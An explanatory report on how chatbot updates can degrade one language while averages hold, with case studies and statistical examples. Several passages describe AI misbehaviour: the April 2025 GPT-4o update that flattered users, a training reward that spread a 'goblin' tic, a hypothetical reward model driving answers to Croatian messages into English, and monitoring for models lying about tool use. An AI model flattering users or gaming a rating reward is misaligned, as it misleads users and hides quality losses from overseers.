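# Detecting per-language regressions before and after chatbot model updates

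## What a per-language regression is and how chatbot updates are tested

On 25 August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, changed the configuration of some of its servers but not the model itself. Until Anthropic undid the change on 2 September, some people who asked Claude a question in English could get Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, according to the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

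Companies revise their chatbots often, and a revision can help most users while it hurts those who write in one particular language. A per-language regression is a worsening in one language between two versions of a model, or of the system that serves it to users, whatever happens to the average over all languages. ("Regression" here is the programmer's word for something that used to work and no longer does. It has nothing to do with the statistical method.)

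Meta's move from Llama 2 to Llama 3 shows how an average can hide large regressions in individual languages. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) tested the large chat versions of both models with prompts in 15 languages and measured how many replies stayed in the user's language on every line. The average fell only from 48.3% to 46.0%, but German fell from 59% to 31% and Indonesian from 62% to 21%, while Arabic rose from 0.3% to 21.7% and Italian from 72% to 88%. These models are old, and Llama 3.1 fixed nearly all of the language confusion.

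A regression is different from a long-standing weakness in a language. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that GPT-5.3 Instant, which OpenAI released in ChatGPT in March 2026, still sounded stilted in Korean and Japanese. That may be a long-standing weakness. Calling it a regression would require evidence that the previous model sounded better.

### What can go wrong in one language

The most obvious failure is a reply entirely in the wrong language, such as an English answer to a message in Arabic. A reply can also start in the right language and switch partway, or stay in the right language except for a stray foreign word. Marchisio and colleagues call all of these language confusion. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025), a later paper on steering models back to the right language, uses the term in much the same way and applies it whether the user asked for a language explicitly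 or only implied it.

Stray words are harder to judge than whole replies because bilingual people mix languages on purpose, which linguists call code-switching. A Japanese user may write "AI" in Latin letters and expect the answer to do the same. *TLPO* (2026), a paper on training models out of language confusion in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, reports experiments under two rules, one that treats English words as neutral and one that treats any unrequested English as an error. Both rules are defensible, but a new version that only uses more English loanwords is worse under the strict rule and unchanged under the lenient one. A team comparing two versions therefore has to choose a rule before it looks at the results.

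A chatbot may also reply in the wrong script or in a neighbouring language, such as simplified Chinese characters for a reader in Taiwan or Malay for a reader of Indonesian. Such replies are a problem for the main automatic tool in this field, language identification software, which labels a text with its most likely language. Marchisio and colleagues ran a free tool of this kind, fastText, on the lines of each reply, but only on stretches of more than four words, because its labels are less precise on shorter ones. They found no off-the-shelf tool for single words, so they used cruder checks. For languages that use the Latin alphabet, their check looks only for characters from outside that alphabet, so it misses a Spanish word in a Portuguese reply.

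Line-by-line labelling may also mix up closely related languages. In the same tests, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, stayed in the user's language in 94% of replies for Indonesian and at least 97.5% for each of the other 14 languages. Confusion with Malay could explain the lower Indonesian score, but the score alone doesn't show whether the model wrote Malay or the labelling tool mistook Indonesian for Malay.

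Some regressions leave the language itself correct. Futurism, citing Wired, reported that ChatGPT keeps irritating Chinese users with a phrase that translates literally as "I will catch you steadily". The phrase is entirely in Chinese, so a language identifier would not flag it. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) acknowledges that problems with tone, relevance and conversational flow "don't always show up in benchmarks".

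An answer can also be fluent and in the right language but worse than before, for example less accurate or less complete. Marchisio and colleagues separate errors of form from errors of content and consider content errors often subtle and hard to evaluate, particularly across many languages.

An update can make a chatbot worse in one language but not others in several ways. One is through new post-training, the stage in which developers show an already trained model good example answers and then reward it for producing more like them. If the examples or rewards in one language are few or poor, answers in that language can get worse while others improve. Rewards can also have side effects. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a 175% rise in ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" after the launch of GPT-5.1 largely to a reward meant for one optional "nerdy" personality; the habit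 then spread to answers without that personality. Developers can also change the system prompt, the standing instructions they place before every conversation. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) describes an instruction that capped most final replies at 100 words and, together with other prompt changes, made Claude worse at coding. A word limit could have quite a different effect in Japanese or Thai, which don't put spaces between words. Finally, the serving system can fail by itself. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes a burst of nonsense answers to faulty results from inference kernels, the low-level code that runs a model on its chips. None of these three accounts describes a fault confined to one language, so it is an inference, though a modest one, that similar changes or failures could cause one.

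### Which language is the right one

Counting wrong-language replies requires deciding which language was right. The locale, the language and region set in the user's app or device, is easy to record but may differ from the language the user writes in. That language may in turn differ from the one the user wants in the reply. Three invented but ordinary cases show these differences.

| Situation | Locale | Language of the message | Language wanted |
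|---|---|---|---|
| A Turkish speaker in Berlin, with a phone set to German, asks for a recipe in Turkish | German | Turkish | Turkish |
| A clerk in Leeds asks in English for a letter in French to a customer | English | English | French |
| A student in Seoul pastes in an English article and adds one line in Korean asking for a summary | Korean | Mostly English | Korean |

A check against the locale would count a perfect Turkish recipe as a failure. A check against the language of the message would also fail the French letter, and probably the Korean summary. If both versions of the chatbot serve the same mix of users, many of these false alarms cancel out in the comparison, but they still add noise, which makes regressions harder to detect in a language with few users.

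The language the user wants the reply in matters most to them and is the hardest to record. Marchisio and colleagues handle this by testing two situations separately. In one, the user writes in a language and implicitly asks for a reply in it. In the other, the user writes in English and explicitly asks for a reply in another language. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) still uses the same two settings. Testing only the first would have missed a large weakness in Command R, a model from the company Cohere, which replied in the right language 98.6% of the time when the two languages matched but only 68.1% of the time when the user asked in English for another language.

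Longer conversations add a complication because the wanted language can change midway. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Gpt-4o-realtime-preview-2025-06-03 is not able to give the answers in correct language*, a developer describes a chat that switches from English to German and back, after which the model keeps answering in German despite instructions to follow only the language of the current message. A check against the conversation's main language could miss this fault if most of the chat was in German.

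### How developers test an update

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of the release process the update went through.

A candidate model goes through offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test prompts and need no live users. OpenAI's cover maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Internal experts also do small spot checks by talking to the model, which OpenAI's staff call "vibe checks". Safety evaluations, which can block a launch, test mostly for direct harms that a malicious user might cause.

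If the candidate still looks good, OpenAI runs a small A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version and the rest keep the old one. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the update. OpenAI judges the results by aggregate metrics, which are calculated across everyone in the test. These metrics are thumbs up and thumbs down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns.

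Developers usually report side-by-side preferences as a win rate, the share of comparisons in which people prefer the new version's answer. The win rate depends on how they count ties. Suppose that in 100 comparisons the new version wins 45, loses 35 and ties 20. Counting each tie as half a win gives 55%, dropping the ties gives 56%, and counting ties as failures to win gives 45%, which looks like a loss even though the new version won more often than it lost. Without the tie rule, a win rate means little, and readers can't compare win rates between languages with different shares of ties.

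OpenAI's account does not mention language at any of these stages. The company may still check languages separately, but the process as described does not require it. The flattering update shows how a fault can get through such a process. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for flattery and released the update based on the evaluation and A/B test results. A fault in one language could get through in the same way, perhaps without any tester who reads that language.

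OpenAI promised that behaviour problems could block a launch even when A/B results looked good, that spot checks would carry more weight, and that some releases would get an opt-in "alpha" phase. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a larger, later change. Before any user sees a candidate model, the company now takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply, has the candidate write a new one, and searches the results for unwanted behaviour.

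This technique could suit languages very well, since it uses real messages in whatever languages people write. So far OpenAI has reported using it to track 20 kinds of disallowed content and misconduct, such as lying about the use of tools, although it says the technique could measure any property of a deployed model. The median forecast missed the real rate by a factor of 1.5. The underlying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports a worst miss by a factor of 21 for GPT-5.4, so a large rise in wrong-language replies would be easier to forecast than a slight one.

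Regressions in small languages can also be hard to detect because of how messages are sampled. Williams and colleagues sample user messages uniformly, so each language has the same share of the sample as of the eligible traffic, and OpenAI does not expect to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a language has 0.05% of the traffic and the new version botches 1 in 100 replies in that language, the fault affects 1 in 200,000 replies across all traffic. That is at the limit of what OpenAI expects to measure, although regular users of the language would soon encounter the fault. Sampling extra conversations in small languages would avoid this problem where enough of them exist.

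Anthropic has also described its testing process and has since tightened it. In 2025 it relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks and "canary" groups, small sets of users who get a change first. After the incident with Thai and Chinese characters, it added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process and committed to running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. The reply cap of April 2026 passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of evaluations run afterwards included one that showed a 3% drop. Anthropic now promises to run a broad suite of evaluations for every change to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding product. For changes that might reduce intelligence, it also promises gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before it is rolled out further.

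The test for unexpected characters is the only step in these accounts that is plainly aimed at language. An English answer to a Spanish question would presumably pass it.

### Five approaches and two disputes

A developer who wants to catch per-language regressions has roughly five options. The easiest is to rely on the overall metrics and assume that a serious regression will change them. Splitting the A/B test results by language can reveal more. Before release, the developer can run a multilingual test suite on both versions and compare their answers to the same prompts. After release, the developer can use language identification to check whether more production replies are in the wrong language. Native speakers can also read a sample of answers and judge whether anything has gone wrong.

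People who agree on this list still disagree on two questions. The first is whether a model judge, a language model that scores answers or picks the better of two, can replace native speakers. Language identification can't detect stilted Korean, so a person or a model has to read the answers, and a model can read thousands of them for what a few hours of human reading would cost. The second question is how much work it takes to cover each language. Every additional language needs its own prompts, its own readers and enough users to measure, so a developer that offers its chatbot in dozens of languages has to decide which of them to test fully.

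## Known cases and how they were noticed

In the public cases, people usually noticed the fault before any test detected it. Four of the six best-documented cases concern language. The other two are the flattering GPT-4o update and ChatGPT's goblins, and OpenAI explained in unusual detail how both got past its tests.

### Faults in the serving system

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT started producing long stretches of nonsense. Users posted screenshots of replies that switched between several languages, included random words and repeated phrases over and over, according to Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)*. The Independent's *ChatGPT has meltdown and starts sending alarming messages to users* describes unprompted "Spanglish", a mixture of Spanish and English.

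OpenAI announced on its status page at 11:40 p.m. that it was investigating reports of unexpected responses, and at 11:47 p.m. that it had identified the issue. At 7:14 a.m., about seven and a half hours after the first notice, it said ChatGPT was operating normally. Users may have seen gibberish for a longer or shorter period than that, because they had complained before the first notice and the fix may have worked well before the last one.

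The cause was a change that OpenAI calls an optimization to the user experience. A language model writes by choosing numbers that stand for tokens, which are pieces of text such as words or parts of words. After the change, the low-level code that runs the model gave wrong results on certain configurations of its graphics chips, so the model chose slightly wrong numbers. A chatbot's tokens cover many languages, so a wrong number can easily stand for a piece of a Spanish word. That probably explains the Spanglish, but it is an inference, since OpenAI's explanation does not mention mixed languages.

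OpenAI also does not say which tests the change had passed. If the fault appeared only on some hardware, a test on other hardware would have missed it, however many languages it covered. There is no sign that one language was affected more than the others, so this is a doubtful example of a per-language regression. It does show that foreign words can appear in replies without a new model.

In August 2025, a fault in Claude could put Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer, or an obvious syntax error in code. This fault was much subtler, because most of the answer could still be good. Anthropic had misconfigured its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips, so a feature meant to speed up the model occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear in that context.

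Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 had the fault from 25 to 28 August, and Claude Sonnet 4 had it until 2 September. It did not affect people who used Claude through other companies' platforms. Anthropic does not say what share of replies contained stray characters. Its report that 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected in the worst hour of 31 August refers to a separate error, which sent requests to the wrong servers during the same weeks.

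The character fault was harder to find because it overlapped with two other bugs. The routing error had started on 5 August, and users had been complaining about worse answers since early that month. When Thai and Chinese characters appeared on 25 August, complaints about them mixed with the existing ones, and a third bug arrived at about the same time. The routing error also tended to affect the same users repeatedly while others saw nothing wrong, so the reports contradicted each other. Anthropic knew that online complaints were increasing but had no clear way to connect them to its recent changes.

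Anthropic gives two reasons why its evaluations missed the faults. First, Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. For example, an answer to a maths problem can contain a Thai word and still end with the right number, and a benchmark that marks only the number would give it full credit. Second, Anthropic relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary by chance, so a small real drop is hard to distinguish from random variation.

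A small test can also miss an intermittent fault. If a fault puts foreign characters into 1 reply in 1,000, a suite of 500 prompts, each run once, has only about a 39% chance of producing a faulty reply. If one does appear, the team has to decide whether a single odd reply out of 500 is worth investigating.

The third bug was especially inconsistent. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the fault could change when engineers turned on debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5. It could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 but undid the change there as a precaution. Anthropic does not link this bug to the foreign characters.

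Anthropic's internal privacy controls also slowed the investigation. They limit how and when engineers can read users' conversations, especially those not sent in as feedback. This protects users, but it kept engineers from seeing the faulty replies they needed to reproduce the bugs. Specific examples from users therefore helped a great deal, and Anthropic asked for more. It also said it would build tools to investigate such reports without weakening privacy.

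Anthropic's description of the stray characters mentions only English prompts, and such characters are easiest to spot in English. A stray Chinese character is much less conspicuous in a Japanese reply, since Japanese uses many characters of Chinese origin. A misplaced Thai word in a Thai reply would just look like bad writing. The fault may have been at least as common in those languages as in English without producing any complaint that Anthropic could recognise.

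### Foreign words without an official explanation

In March 2026, people chatting with ChatGPT in English began to report Arabic words in the middle of sentences. The evidence for this case is much weaker. The date of the first reports, around 24 March, comes from AI Productivity's *ChatGPT Users Report Random Arabic Words Appearing in English Responses*, a post on a small website about AI tools. Better-known outlets covered the story second-hand. The Uruguayan newspaper El País (*Alerta por fallos recurrentes en ChatGPT*) and the Syrian state news agency SANA (*مستخدمون يرصدون إدراج كلمات عربية في محادثات إنكليزية عبر ChatGPT*) both draw on the New York Post. Подмосковье сегодня (*Восстание машин*), a news site for the Moscow region, draws on the Daily Mail. So there are fewer independent reports than articles, and all of them seem to rest on users' online posts.

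The users' descriptions agree fairly well. Most mention Arabic, and some mention Hebrew, Hindi, Armenian, Chinese, Russian or Spanish. The fault was intermittent, and the replies were otherwise normal English. One user quoted in El País saw the fault twice on a phone and once on a computer, so a problem with a single device is unlikely.

A Reddit user, whose account Подмосковье сегодня repeats, reported that the Arabic word in a recipe meant "low" and guessed that ChatGPT should have written "low-fat yoghurt". If that was typical, the model was producing words with the right meaning in the wrong language, unlike in February 2024, when the words often meant nothing.

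SANA and Подмосковье сегодня both give roughly the same explanation, that the model picks a likely next token and sometimes that token belongs to another language. This is reasonable but incomplete. They add that a foreign token may be chosen because it takes less processing, which is doubtful, since a model normally does about the same amount of work whichever token it picks. El País also reports that ChatGPT, when asked about the foreign words, replied that they had slipped in by mistake. This reply isn't evidence of a cause, because a chatbot can't inspect the servers it runs on.

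AI Productivity wrote at the time that OpenAI had not acknowledged the problem, and none of the other three articles quotes an explanation from the company. The cause is therefore unknown, as are the model involved, the tests that missed the fault, and when or whether it ended. No one has published a count of such replies before and after an update. ChatGPT may have got worse in March 2026, or a rare, older fault may have suddenly drawn attention, since people who have read about Arabic words in ChatGPT are more likely to post a screenshot when they see one.

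Developers described similar trouble in OpenAI models outside the ChatGPT app, though nothing connects their reports to the Arabic words. In *Started seeing GPT 4.1 in eastus2 responding in spanish*, posted on a Microsoft help forum on 19 March 2026, V (2026) asked whether anyone else was getting Spanish replies from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that Microsoft hosts. V's software used the model to rewrite users' queries. All the messages were in English, and the instructions were never to translate. V had dismissed one Spanish reply the day before as a one-off, then found two more. The only answer on the page is AI-generated general advice, which does not confirm a fault on Microsoft's side.

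In another thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *5.4 API Chinese Characters shown in responses during tool calls*, a developer reports Chinese characters in GPT-5.4's output that looked like an advertisement when translated. The developer first saw them the week before, despite having changed nothing. Another participant suspected that the developer's own code was garbling the text, which would mean the problem didn't come from the model.

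Developers like these can notice a reply in Spanish more easily than people who chat, because the developers' software repeatedly sends the same kind of request and should get the same kind of reply. Someone who sees one odd word in a chat will probably just start a new conversation, which AI Productivity also recommends.

### Verbal habits

The best-known fault in Chinese is ChatGPT's phrase "我会稳稳地接住你" (literally "I will steadily catch you"), which signals that it is willing to talk about feelings. *ChatGPT Is Saying VWeird Things in Chinese*, Wilkins's summary for Futurism of Wired's May 2026 report, includes a smoother translation by Wired's Zeyi Yang, "I'll hold you steadily through whatever comes". The sentence has become a meme, with pictures of ChatGPT as a giant inflatable airbag waiting to break someone's fall. ChatGPT also tends to say "砍一刀" (roughly "slash the price"), a slogan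 Chinese readers know from the shopping platform Pinduoduo.

Wired suggests the cause is mode collapse, in which a model's output narrows to a few forms. According to this explanation, the people who rate answers during training unknowingly prefer familiar phrases, and the model learns to use them everywhere. Max Spero, who runs the AI-writing detection company Pangram, told Wired that developers have no way to tell a model that a good phrase stops being good after ten uses.

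Spero's remark also suggests why ordinary tests would miss the habit. A rater who sees only one answer finds a kind sentence in correct Chinese, and may well like it. The sentence becomes annoying through repetition, which a test that scores each answer separately doesn't measure. Counting phrases across thousands of answers would reveal the repetition, but someone who reads Chinese would still have to decide which frequent phrases are annoying and which are simply common.

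Wilkins does not say when the habit first appeared or in which version of ChatGPT, so it may not be a regression, or it may have grown over several versions.

OpenAI counted words in its investigation of goblins, and its account, published in April 2026, shows how much such a search depends on luck. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included, and the company found the rise in "goblin" and a 52% rise in "gremlin". Neither increase looked especially alarming at the time, and ChatGPT kept using the words.

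A few months later, with GPT-5.4, OpenAI and its users noticed an even bigger increase. This time the company broke down its production replies by the personality users had selected. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT replies but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", which is about 78 times as many mentions per reply as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The breakdown led OpenAI to the training reward behind that personality. Engineers compared pairs of answers to the same task, one with a creature in it and one without. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to get a higher reward. During training, the habit also grew at nearly the same relative pace in answers without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI thinks some of the goblin-heavy answers later became training examples, which made the model even more likely to mention goblins.

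OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. Employees who tested it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, immediately noticed the goblin mentions, and the company added an instruction to suppress them. So an apparently harmless habit persisted for months after OpenAI first measured it, even though the company could count every occurrence.

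A phrase in Chinese or Korean could spread in the same way, and a breakdown by language could reveal it just as the breakdown by personality revealed the goblins. But the goblins were easier to notice because OpenAI's own employees ran into them at work and found them funny. Employees would notice a tiresome phrase in Korean only if some of them used the product in Korean.

### An update that looked good in its tests

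In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The decision is easier to understand because none of the testers had explicitly named flattery as the problem. Some were more worried about a change in tone and style, and they had no figure to weigh against the A/B results. A native speaker who reports that a new version sounds a little stiff in Polish would likewise be describing a change in tone without a figure to support it.

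The A/B results were also less independent of the training than they looked. Among other changes, the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, which also count in OpenAI's A/B tests. A model that flatters people can do well on both the reward and the tests. OpenAI does not make this connection itself, although it says user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

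Testing each change separately had not helped either. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. A team that approves each change after testing it separately in Turkish, then ships them all together, runs a similar risk.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* that users were complaining openly that the chatbot was sucking up to them, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised a fix. The episode lasted only about five days, partly because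 OpenAI had a previous version ready and partly because the fault was obvious to so many people at once.

### The Croatian story

In a widely repeated anecdote, Croatian users gave ChatGPT's answers so many thumbs down that the model learned to stop speaking Croatian. This would be the clearest case of a per-language regression if it were true. *Lost in Translation*, a blog post from the translation company Ciklopea, repeats the anecdote as "a popular story from the AI community" and names no source, model or date.

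OpenAI has confirmed that it used thumbs ratings as a training reward in 2025, and such a reward could in principle push a model away from a language whose speakers give harsh ratings. That makes the story possible but doesn't show that it happened. Good evidence would be a statement from OpenAI, or a count of Croatian replies to Croatian messages before and after a particular update. Until such evidence appears, the story is best treated as unconfirmed.

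### What the cases share

No published account describes an automatic test finding the fault first. Users or employees noticed something odd, often without being able to say exactly what, and any measurement came afterwards. One researcher happened to remember a word, which led to the most precise figures, those on goblins.

How long a fault lasted seems to depend on its cause. OpenAI ended the gibberish of February 2024 within hours of its first notice, and Anthropic removed the stray characters within nine days. The goblins took months to fix because the habit had entered the next model's training before OpenAI understood it. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is plausible, since a company can quickly undo a faulty server setting or restore the previous model, but has no obvious version to restore when a habit has developed over several versions.

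The cases are also a biased sample. Three of the four language cases became known because foreign words or characters appeared in conversations with English speakers, and the fourth comes from Chinese, which has more native speakers than any other language. *ChatGPT Users Are Now Mostly Non-English* (Southern, 2026) reports OpenAI data showing that most people on ChatGPT's consumer plans now use it in languages other than English, and that use is growing fastest in Africa and Asia. If faults became public in proportion to the number of people who encounter them, English would hardly dominate the list.

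A more likely explanation is that some faults are easier to see than others. When Arabic script appears in an English recipe, any journalist can see the fault in a screenshot. A Swahili answer that is slightly clumsier than last month's is much harder to show that way, and the reader may well blame the question or assume that the chatbot was never much good at Swahili. The two best-explained language faults are also known in detail only because OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publish the causes.

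The public record therefore doesn't show how often updates cause per-language regressions or which languages they affect most. Even if most regressions were small quality losses in languages with few users, the well-known cases would probably be much the same.

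## Relying on overall metrics, and how an average hides one language

A team that relies on overall metrics checks a few overall numbers before it releases an update, such as average benchmark accuracy, the win rate across all comparisons, and the share of thumbs up among all ratings. If these numbers hold or rise, the team ships the update. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, write that developers judge new releases almost entirely by average accuracy. They give no figures for this, but the claim is consistent with OpenAI's account of its A/B tests, which use aggregate metrics.

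### The case for overall metrics

Relying on overall metrics is easier to defend than it may sound, because much of what an update changes has little to do with any one language. A model that gets better at arithmetic in English will usually get better at it in Turkish too.

The total is also more precise than the figure for any one language. The random error in a percentage shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, so a language with 0.5% of the ratings has an error about 14 times as large as the total's. A half-point improvement may be clear in the total but undetectable in Slovenian.

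Checking every language separately also produces false alarms. Suppose a team checks 50 languages and flags any drop so large that luck alone would produce it only 5% of the time. If the update changes nothing, the team should expect two or three alarms, and the chance of at least one is about 92%. Someone has to investigate each alarm, and after many false ones, few people will take the next seriously.

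A company can often undo a bad release, but only after somebody notices the fault. OpenAI, for example, undid its flattering GPT-4o update within days.

### How far gains carry over between languages

The best recent evidence that gains carry over between languages comes from Google DeepMind. In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models from five families on three benchmarks: school maths problems in 11 languages, harder multiple-choice questions in 29, and factual questions in 12. Each factual question was based on a Wikipedia article that exists in only one language. The researchers compared each model's accuracy in a source language with its average accuracy in the other languages, the targets. The source language was English for the first two benchmarks and the language of the article for the third.

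On all three benchmarks, target accuracy rose almost linearly with accuracy in the source language, which accounted for more than 94% of the variation in target accuracy between models.

A model can therefore improve in Bengali because it has improved at everything. To separate this from better transfer, Bajpai and colleagues asked each question ten times in each language and fitted a line *t = m × s*, where *s* is the share of correct answers to a question in the source language and *t* is the share in the target languages. The slope *m* is their transfer score. With a score of 0.8, a model that always answers a question correctly in English answers it correctly about 80% of the time in the target languages.

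OpenAI's two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, both score about 0.82 for carrying knowledge across languages on the factual questions. The larger model still answers more of them correctly in the target languages (25.4% versus 18.0%) because it has more knowledge to carry over, which is what a defender of overall metrics would hope for.

Transfer has also improved on two of the benchmarks. A group of newer models had a median score of 0.97 on the maths problems, against 0.90 for older ones, and 0.93 against 0.75 on the multiple-choice questions. Transfer did not improve on the factual questions. Bajpai and colleagues warn that the training data of newer models may have included some of the test questions, which would make their transfer look better than it is.

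None of this rules out a regression in one language, because the target accuracy is an average. The multiple-choice benchmark has 28 target languages, so a fall of 20 points in one of them would lower the target average by only 0.7 points. The straight line is also less precise for judging a single update than it sounds. If the models' target accuracies have a standard deviation of 20 points, a fit of 94% still typically leaves them about 5 points off the line, and many updates gain less than that. The benchmarks also check only whether the answer is correct, not which language it is written in.

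A comparison of two small open models shows how far one language can differ from the overall score. *MADE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of cooperating AI agents built at Huawei to search benchmark results for patterns of this kind. On another version of the same maths problems, Qwen3-8B scored 79.6% over all languages and Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.2%, but in Swahili Qwen scored only 42.4% and Llama 55.2%. The models come from different companies, so this isn't a regression between versions of one model. But a developer whose chatbot ran on the Llama model could well switch to the Qwen model for its higher overall score, and Swahili users would then get a much worse product.

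Liu and colleagues also compared four small models on 301 combinations of language and task. The model that did best overall was the best choice in 88% of them, so the overall result is a decent guide for someone who knows nothing else. But a company that serves dozens of languages will regularly run into the other 12%.

### Dilution

How much one language can move a total depends only on its share and on how far it has fallen behind the rest. If a language has a share *s* of the comparisons and a win rate *L*, and all the others together have a win rate *R*, then

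total = *R* − *s* × (*R* − *L*).

If a language makes up 0.5% of the comparisons and its speakers prefer the new version only 30% of the time, while everyone else prefers it 52% of the time, the overall rate is 51.9%. The 22-point gap lowers the average by only 0.11 points (0.5% of 22), so a team that looks only at the overall rate has no reason to suspect a problem.

The same formula gives the share of all comparisons at which one language's losses bring the overall win rate down to 50%. If the new version wins 30% of comparisons in that language, the share is about 9%. If it loses every comparison in the language, the share is 3.8%, and most languages in a global chatbot are likely to have less than that. Eighteen languages with 0.5% each could all fall to a 30% win rate together, and the new version would still come out very slightly ahead overall.

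One could argue that the overall metric should favor the new version because far more people are better off with it. In 100,000 comparisons without ties, the new version wins 3,980 more than it loses among the majority and loses 200 more than it wins in the small language.

A win rate counts which answer people preferred but not how strongly they preferred it, so a higher overall win rate doesn't show that an update's gains outweigh its losses. Most of the wins in widely used languages may come from slightly better wording, while the losses in a smaller language may come from replies that its speakers can't read. A company may still decide to accept those losses, but it has to know about them to make that decision.

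An average that gives every language the same weight, whatever its traffic, can still hide a regression in one language. If one of 50 languages is at 30% and the rest are at 52%, the average is still 51.6%. Equal weighting also gives a few hundred noisy comparisons in a small language as much influence as millions in English.

### Users who leave

Dilution at least moves the total in the right direction. When the update drives people away, the total can go up.

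Suppose speakers of one language give 2% of all ratings, and 60% of their ratings are positive, compared with 90% for everyone else. The overall share of positive ratings is 89.4%. Then a new version makes the chatbot worse in that language, and half of these users leave. For every 100 ratings before the update, there are now 99, of which 88.8 are positive, so the overall share rises to 89.7%. If the other half leave as well, it reaches 90%.

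This calculation assumes that the users who stay are as satisfied as before. If the chatbot got bad enough to drive away half its users in a language, the rest are presumably less satisfied too. Even then, their approval could drop from 60% to about 31% before the overall approval rate fell below its old value.

An A/B test can avoid this problem by counting users instead of ratings. The company knows how many users it assigned to each version, so it can compare the shares who are still active two weeks later. If the language has 2% of the users and half of them leave, the new version's group loses an extra 1% of its users, which a large test could well detect. However, the test may end before these users leave, because someone who has used a chatbot daily for a year may put up with clumsy answers for a month before trying a competitor.

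### A changing mix of languages

The mix of languages behind a total can change when users leave. It can also change for reasons unrelated to the update, such as a launch in a new country or the start of the school year. The invented figures below compare ratings from the month before an update with those from the month after it.

| Language | Ratings before | Positive before | Ratings after | Positive after |
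|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60,000 | 90% | 80,000 | 89% |
| Hindi | 40,000 | 70% | 20,000 | 68% |
| Both | 100,000 | 82.0% | 100,000 | 84.8% |

Approval fell in both English and Hindi, yet overall approval rose by almost three points. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, where every group moves one way and the total moves the other because the group sizes have changed. English speakers, who give more positive ratings, went from providing 60% of the ratings to 80%.

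The team can correct for this by holding the language mix constant. Applying the old shares to the new approval rates gives 60% of 89 plus 40% of 68, or 80.6%, which correctly shows a decline from 82.0% before the update. But this calculation requires the approval rate in each language, and once the team has those rates, it no longer depends on the total.

A properly randomised A/B test largely avoids Simpson's paradox, since both versions start with nearly the same mix of users during the same weeks. The paradox is mainly a danger in comparisons over time, which a company must rely on once every user has the new version. It can also occur in an A/B test if the new version changes which users stay or which users leave ratings.

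The paradox can also make overall approval fall while the product improves in every language, and this may be the more common case for a chatbot with a growing international audience. It can happen if new users in Africa and Asia, where ChatGPT's use is growing fastest, give lower ratings than existing users. A team that has seen this a few times may blame the mix of users even when a real regression caused the drop.

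### When the metric favours the regression

An average user rating can hide a loss of quality in one language. If the company also trains its model on those ratings, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in 2025, the training can help cause such a loss.

Companies often use such ratings to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer. During the chatbot's training, it writes several answers to the same message, the reward model scores them, and the chatbot becomes more likely to write answers like the highest-scoring ones.

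Suppose Croatian speakers are harsher raters than English speakers, giving a thumbs up 60% of the time for answers that English speakers would approve 90% of the time. A reward model trained on all these ratings may learn that Croatian text tends to get low ratings, and score a good Croatian answer at 0.6. If an answer to a Croatian message is in English, the reward model may score it at 0.75, because most of the English text in its training data had good ratings. Training then makes English answers to Croatian messages more likely. Croatian speakers may stop using the product as a result, which would raise the company's approval rate because they gave fewer thumbs up. The unconfirmed story about ChatGPT and Croatian could have happened this way.

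Switching to English raises the chatbot's reward only if the reward model wrongly links the low ratings to Croatian answers rather than to Croatian speakers. If it has learned that any answer to a Croatian message gets lower ratings, all the answers lose the same amount and switching to English gains nothing. Enough examples of English answers that Croatian speakers disliked would correct the mistake.

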